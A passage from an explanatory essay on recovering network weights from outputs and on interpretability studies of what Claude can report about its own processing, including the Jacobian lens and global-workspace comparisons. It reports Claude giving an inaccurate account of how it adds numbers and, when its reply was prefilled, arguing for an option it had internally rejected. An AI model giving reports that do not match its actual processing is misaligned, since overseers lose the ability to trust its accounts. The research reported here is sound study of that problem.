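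This is better evidence than the skull that a network's interior affects what it can learn. But the version closest to the butterfly experiment, in the second row, only halved the number of steps. In the last row, an organiser that had learned nothing also helped, which suggests that some of the benefit comes simply from restricting how much the activations can vary. The step counts also leave out the extra computation the organiser needs. Nobody has yet shown the same benefit in a large language model.

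### When outputs reveal every weight

Some theorems seem to rule out two different networks with the same output. In *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, Fefferman and Markel show that if a network can be tested with any input, its outputs are enough, in principle, to determine the number of layers, the number of neurons in each layer, and every weight. Fefferman gave the full proof in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* (1994).

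The theorem allows two trivial changes: reordering the neurons in a layer, and reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a neuron, along with its bias (a constant added to its input). It applies to networks that use the S-shaped function tanh. Every weight must be nonzero, the biases in a layer must be nonzero and differ in size, and certain ratios of weights must not be simple fractions. Without such conditions, two neurons could have identical inputs and biases. The output would then depend only on the sum of their outgoing weights, so nobody could work out the individual weights from it.

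The proof extends the input from real to complex numbers and uses the points where the output is no longer well behaved. In the first layer, these points are evenly spaced. In each later layer, they cluster around the points from the layer before. The proof recovers the layers from this clustering and the weights from the spacing.

ReLU networks allow a more visual argument. Take a network with one input and two hidden neurons:

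*f*(*x*) = 2 · ReLU(*x* − 1) − 3 · ReLU(*x* − 3)

Its graph is flat up to 1, rises with a slope of 2 until 3, and then falls with a slope of −1. Each neuron bends the graph where it switches on, so one switches on at 1 and the other at 3. The changes in slope, +2 and −3, give the outgoing weights. If we know there are two hidden neurons, then without changing the graph we can only swap them or rescale them, for example by doubling a neuron's incoming weight and bias and halving its outgoing weight.

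*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) extends this idea to networks with many inputs and layers. In these networks, each neuron switches on or off along a surface in the space of inputs. A later neuron's surface bends where it crosses an earlier neuron's, and the size of the bend reveals the weight between them. The method works only if these surfaces cross and every switch changes the output's slope. For instance, if a later neuron is active only when an earlier one is off, the weight between them has no effect and the method cannot recover it.

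In tests, Rolnick and Körding very accurately recovered the first layer of networks with two, three or four layers, and most of the second layer of two-layer networks. They chose the inputs and received precise outputs. Adding noise to the outputs would make the method fail.

*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that almost every ReLU architecture has some range of weights that the output determines completely, provided the input and hidden layers each have a width of at least two. But it also shows that in some networks the weights can vary without changing the output, even though no neuron is redundant.

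These results depend largely on the ReLU. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) studies networks without any such function, where the hidden activations can change continuously while the output stays the same. One layer applies a reversible transformation and the next undoes it, as in Anderson's argument about mental representations. A ReLU between the layers blocks most of these transformations, because replacing negative numbers with zero after the transformation gives a different result than replacing them before it.

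### Why the two skulls do not contradict the theorems

The theorems assume exact outputs for a continuous range of inputs. The two skulls match only approximately, at 65,536 points. A simpler example shows why this matters. Suppose we can test the network above only at 0, 2 and 4. A second network, *g*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) − 0.5 · ReLU(*x* − 2), gives the same answers at those points:

| Input | First network, *f* | Second network, *g* |
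|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |

The two networks' neurons switch on at different places and have different outgoing weights, and reordering or rescaling the neurons cannot turn one network into the other. Testing them at 1 or 3 would tell them apart. Similarly, the skull networks might produce different colours at points between the pixels or outside the frame.

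Two networks whose outputs approximately agree could have different weights even if they were compared on unlimited inputs. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (2018) proves that two networks can have almost identical outputs even when no weights that produce the first network's outputs are close to any that produce the second's. A small remaining error in the copied skull is therefore weak evidence that its weights are similar to the original's.

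The skull networks also fall outside both theorems. They mix several kinds of function, and the bred one has many weights of zero and many neurons that only copy a number forward. The picture also loses information about the networks' outputs. The program displays any brightness above 1 as 1, so two networks that output 1.2 and 3 for the same pixel would draw it equally bright.

### Weights without concepts

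Even if researchers recovered the weights perfectly and could see inside the network, they would still have to find the concepts in it.

Kumar and colleagues knew every weight in both networks. They found a weight in the bred network that opened the skull's mouth when changed, but none in the trained copy that changed the skull in a meaningful way. Someone who reconstructed the trained copy perfectly from its outputs might therefore still have no node to label "mouth".

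## What Claude can report about its own processing

Unlike the skull networks, which could output only colours, a language model can answer questions about itself. If its answers were accurate, researchers could learn how it is organised by asking it. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues reported that one of Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanations did not match what they had found inside the model.

### How Claude explained its addition

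In the attribution graph for 36 + 59, the path for the approximate size might narrow the sum to between 88 and 97, while the path for the last digit uses the 6 and the 9 to work out that the sum ends in 5. Only 95 fits both. This method doesn't carry a 1 from the ones column to the tens. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

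Schools teach addition this way, and many people have written explanations of it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating those explanations, but had to develop its own internal method for calculating them.

### People who explain choices they did not make

People also give confident explanations that cannot be true. In a 2005 experiment on choice blindness, Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. Three times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed at the time in only 13% of these trials. Otherwise they usually explained why they had preferred the face in front of them, with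 about as much detail and confidence as when nothing had been switched. One said they liked earrings, though the woman they had chosen wore none.

So people can produce fluent reasons without consulting whatever caused their choice. The experiment doesn't show that they always do this, because the participants had been misled about what they chose.

Split-brain patients show how such errors can arise from the brain's organisation. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of these patients' brains to treat epilepsy. Gazzaniga and LeDoux showed a chicken claw to one patient's left hemisphere, which controls speech, and a snowy scene to the right. The patient's left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, pointed to a picture of a shovel. When asked why, the patient answered using the left hemisphere, which had never received the information about the snow, and said that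 you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), draw a parallel between choice blindness and Claude's account of how it adds numbers, but they caution that the evidence for it is still thin. Researchers have to look inside a language model to find out whether it also has parts it cannot report on.

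### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) describes a search for the representations that Claude can put into words. The method, called the Jacobian lens, measures which words an internal activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text.

For each token, a transformer keeps an activation vector that every layer reads and adds to. Call this vector **h**(ℓ, *t*), for layer ℓ and token *t*. A tiny change to it also changes the last layer's vectors, both for that token and for later ones. The Jacobian is a table of numbers that gives the size of these changes. The researchers calculated it for a thousand short texts and took the average:

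*J*(ℓ) = average of ∂**h**(last, *t*′) / ∂**h**(ℓ, *t*)

The average covers all the texts, every token *t*, and every token *t*′ from *t* onwards. To read an activation, they multiply it by this table and then apply the model's own final step:

word probabilities = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*(ℓ) · **h**(ℓ, *t*)))

Here norm rescales the vector, *W* turns it into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words.

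The averaging separates what an activation stands for from how the model uses it in a particular text. In this invented example, slightly increasing an activation for Texas raises the scores of two words by different amounts in three texts.

| Text | Effect on "Texas" | Effect on "Austin" |
|---|---|---|
| Question about a state's capital | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Question about which state a city is in | 0.8 | 0 |
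| News story about a state | 0.6 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 |

From the first text alone, we would label the activation "Austin". But on average the activation promotes "Texas" more, so the lens ranks "Texas" higher. Gurnee and colleagues also tried the tuned lens, an older method that learns to predict the model's final output from its activations. It tended to show the answer and miss the steps leading to it.

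The lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. "J-space" is the researchers' name for the set of vectors formed by adding a small number of these directions, typically no more than 25.

### A small share of the activity

The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations at any layer. To test how much it affects the model's answers, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, "soccer" was high on the lens's list. When they replaced the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model named rugby.

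They then took the model's full representation of each concept, built without the lens, and split it into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it. The part inside accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. They repeated the swap with each part, at equal strength, for sports, countries, animals and other categories.

| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's top five answers |
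|---|---|
| Lens directions | 88% |
| The part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% |
| The part outside | 5% |

When they also kept the new concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers, the 5% fell to zero.

Some of this is built into the method, since the lens picks out directions by their effect on words. More surprisingly, the same directions carry reasoning steps that the model never writes down. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and "spider" appears in the J-space before it answers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" there changes the answer to 6. On 50 such questions, these swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

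Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the numbers. If the direction for "spider" contained a little of "8", and the animal swap changed the answer directly that way, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In a larger test with 90 questions, the researchers again split each intermediate concept in two. Swapping the part inside the J-space changed the answer 61% of the time. Swapping the rest changed it 28% of the time, and only 6% when they held the J-space fixed.

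For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers of Opus 4.5. It shows these results but not how the network got from 4 and 17 to 21. If Claude's reports draw on the J-space, Claude should be better at reporting that it passed through 21 and 42 than at explaining how it did any single addition. This would fit both the mistake about carrying the 1 and Dehaene and Naccache's remark that human introspection is largely limited to slow, step-by-step thinking.

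Small numbers may be a special case. Swapping one country for another redirected 42 of 48 answers about capitals, languages and similar facts, but swapping small numbers redirected none of 48. Either the model calculates with small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens has the wrong directions for them.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested self-report directly. They told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, then wrote the start of its reply, which claimed it had detected one. When they added the direction for "lightning" while the model was reading the question, it completed the reply with "lightning". It identified the planted concept in a majority of trials, but because the researchers supplied the claim of detection, the test doesn't show that the model would notice a planted concept unprompted.

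### Naming French while writing Spanish

Some tasks require the same information but don't depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage followed by various questions and instructions, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space.

| Task | Normal response | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Say "hello" in it | Hola | Bonjour |
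| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language (it contained a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

The same pattern appeared across eight passages. The swap changed only the activations over the question, so the model could still use the unaltered ones over the passage. It evidently did so when writing, but not when naming the language. The swap showed which tasks depended on "Spanish" in the J-space. Reading the J-space alone would not have shown this, because "Spanish" was about equally prominent there for all the tasks.

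In a second experiment, line length appeared in the J-space only when the model was asked about it. The model read a passage with lines of roughly equal length. When it continued the passage, it broke its lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping numbers there had no effect. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. After they replaced the forties with the sixties in the J-space, it answered 65. When they asked for only the first letter of the number, the same swap changed the answer from F to S. The results were similar across 11 passages.

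The model tracked line length all along, but the question brought the number into a form that the model could report. A sensible answer about a concept therefore doesn't show that the concept was reportable before the question was asked.

### Removing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues next removed the ten most active lens directions at every token, across layer ranges of different sizes. They kept the directions for words the model was about to output, so that any damage would affect its thinking and not just its output. They then tested Sonnet 4.5 on 14 tasks.

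Even the heaviest removal hardly affected performance on answering multiple-choice questions, finding answers in a passage, recognising sentiment or judging whether a sentence was grammatical. Two-step reasoning, which had been nearly perfect, fell almost to zero. Performance on analogies, summaries, translation and sonnets fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematical word problems dropped much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it could then store the intermediate results in the text.

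Difficulty alone doesn't determine which tasks depend on the J-space. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve it. But open-ended trivia questions were among the tasks that suffered badly, while multiple-choice questions, which also test knowledge, did not. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that "automatic" processing in a language model could be defined as processing that doesn't depend on the J-space. The finding that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would then be true by definition, and only the list of tasks that bypass it would be informative.

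Self-report also depends on a small part of the network. In the relevant layers, the researchers switched off the 1% of attention heads that were best at copying J-space content from one token to another. The model then identified planted concepts in 9% of trials, down from 54%. Its top next-token prediction changed at only 5% of positions in ordinary text, compared with 2% when they switched off random heads.

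### The comparison with conscious access

The study takes its name from global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. According to the theory, many specialised systems in the brain work in parallel and without awareness. A person becomes conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all these systems, including those that control speech. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the best-known account of how neurons might do this, call the discovery of the J-space a landmark in consciousness research. They know the study well but are not detached from it, because they discussed drafts with Anthropic's researchers, who ran new tests partly in response.

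The paper draws several parallels between the J-space and the brain's workspace. Both hold what the system can report, use the same information for many purposes, and leave routine processing to other mechanisms. The J-space's directions also have unusually strong and widespread connections to the rest of the network, much as workspace theory predicts for neurons in the brain's workspace.

One test resembles a standard method in consciousness research, in which people have to avoid an answer that something has brought to mind. Avoiding it is a sign of conscious processing, because people can give the answer without being aware of what prompted it. The model read about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and had to name either the country or a different one. Removing "France" from the earlier J-space layers hardly affected its ability to name France. But when it had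 to name a different country, it answered "France" about five times as often as it did without the removal.

Dehaene and Naccache also describe important differences. In the brain, loops of connections keep information active in the workspace, whereas a transformer passes information forward through its layers once for each token. The succession of layers and the model's ability to reread what it has written may partly make up for the lack of loops. The theory also predicts dedicated neurons with long-distance connections. The J-space has no such neurons, and its directions run through the same neurons that carry everything else. This is another reason not to expect anything like a concept cell for each reportable word.

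The J-space also seems to hold more than human working memory. About 25 directions are active at once, while most estimates for people are three or four items. But many of these directions belong to the same idea. For example, after the model read "shark", the lens also showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present at a time across all the workspace layers, and one or two at any single layer.

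Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection Anthropic invited, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues doubt that the evidence yet establishes even a single workspace. They accept that some representations are specially available for report and reasoning. But the lens selects directions that influence later words, so we should expect those directions to be influential, and their influence could work through many separate mechanisms.

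### Limits and a replication

The lens can identify only concepts that are single tokens. "Blackmail" shows up as "black", and a reader has to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues built an extension for longer words, but it sometimes jumped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens produces mostly noise. This may mean that nothing reportable has formed yet, or that the averaged table works poorly for layers so far from the output.

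The more serious limit for a concept graph is that the lens produces a list, which may include "spider", "legs" and "eight" but doesn't show how they are related. Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, thinks it is useful to view a model's computation as a causal graph of concepts, and counts the lens among the methods that find the nodes but not the steps between them. Swaps can test a particular edge, such as the one from "spider" to 8, but someone has to propose that edge first.

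Nanda and two colleagues also repeated parts of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, using an early draft of the paper.

| Experiment | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item the model reports | Weak effect in the expected direction |
| Holding a concept in mind while copying a text | Moderate success |
| Intermediate steps in other languages | Replicated |
| Two-step factual questions | Some effect, but swapping the answer itself always worked better |
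| Planning rhymes, and arithmetic | Did not replicate |

The fourth result raises the objection about spiders and eights again. In Qwen, the directions for "France" and "Paris" may be so closely related that swapping one partly swaps the other. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy, and that the failures in the last row may be due to mistakes in the replication or to a weaker model. He still thinks there is good support for the central finding, an internal space for intermediate results, but gives no opinion on the comparison with consciousness. The replication is better evidence that such a space exists than it is for the detailed account of what Claude uses it for.

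### What a conversation leaves out

If this account is broadly right, a conversation with a model shows only the part of its processing that it can put into words, and the rest may be organised differently. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to imagine that a piece of JavaScript code was written in Python. "Python" rose sharply in the J-space, but a probe that read the programming language from activations outside the J-space hardly moved. Across four tests of this kind, instructions to imagine something shifted the outside probes by at most about one standard deviation, whereas real examples shifted them by three to six. The instruction changed what the model could say about the code, apparently without changing how it had registered the code.

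Much of what lies outside may have no convenient name. The researchers split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder and checked which lined up with a few lens directions. At most about 15% did at any layer, excluding features that simply trigger the next word. The features least aligned with the lens mostly tracked grammar and other details of the text, such as the counter in a loop that counts down or the first digit of a page range in a citation. A map drawn by questioning ChatGPT would probably contain no nodes like these, however many questions its author asked.

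A model may also not report everything it could. The researchers had Sonnet 4.5 choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, and then started its reply with the option it had rejected. "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-space, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the rejected option.

Other kinds of behaviour can reveal some of what self-reports miss. The places where Claude breaks its lines show that it tracks their length, even when no number is in the J-space. Its arithmetic mistakes might also be evidence of how it adds. But an answer of 85 to 36 + 59 could mean either that it failed to carry the 1 or that it got the approximate size of the sum wrong.
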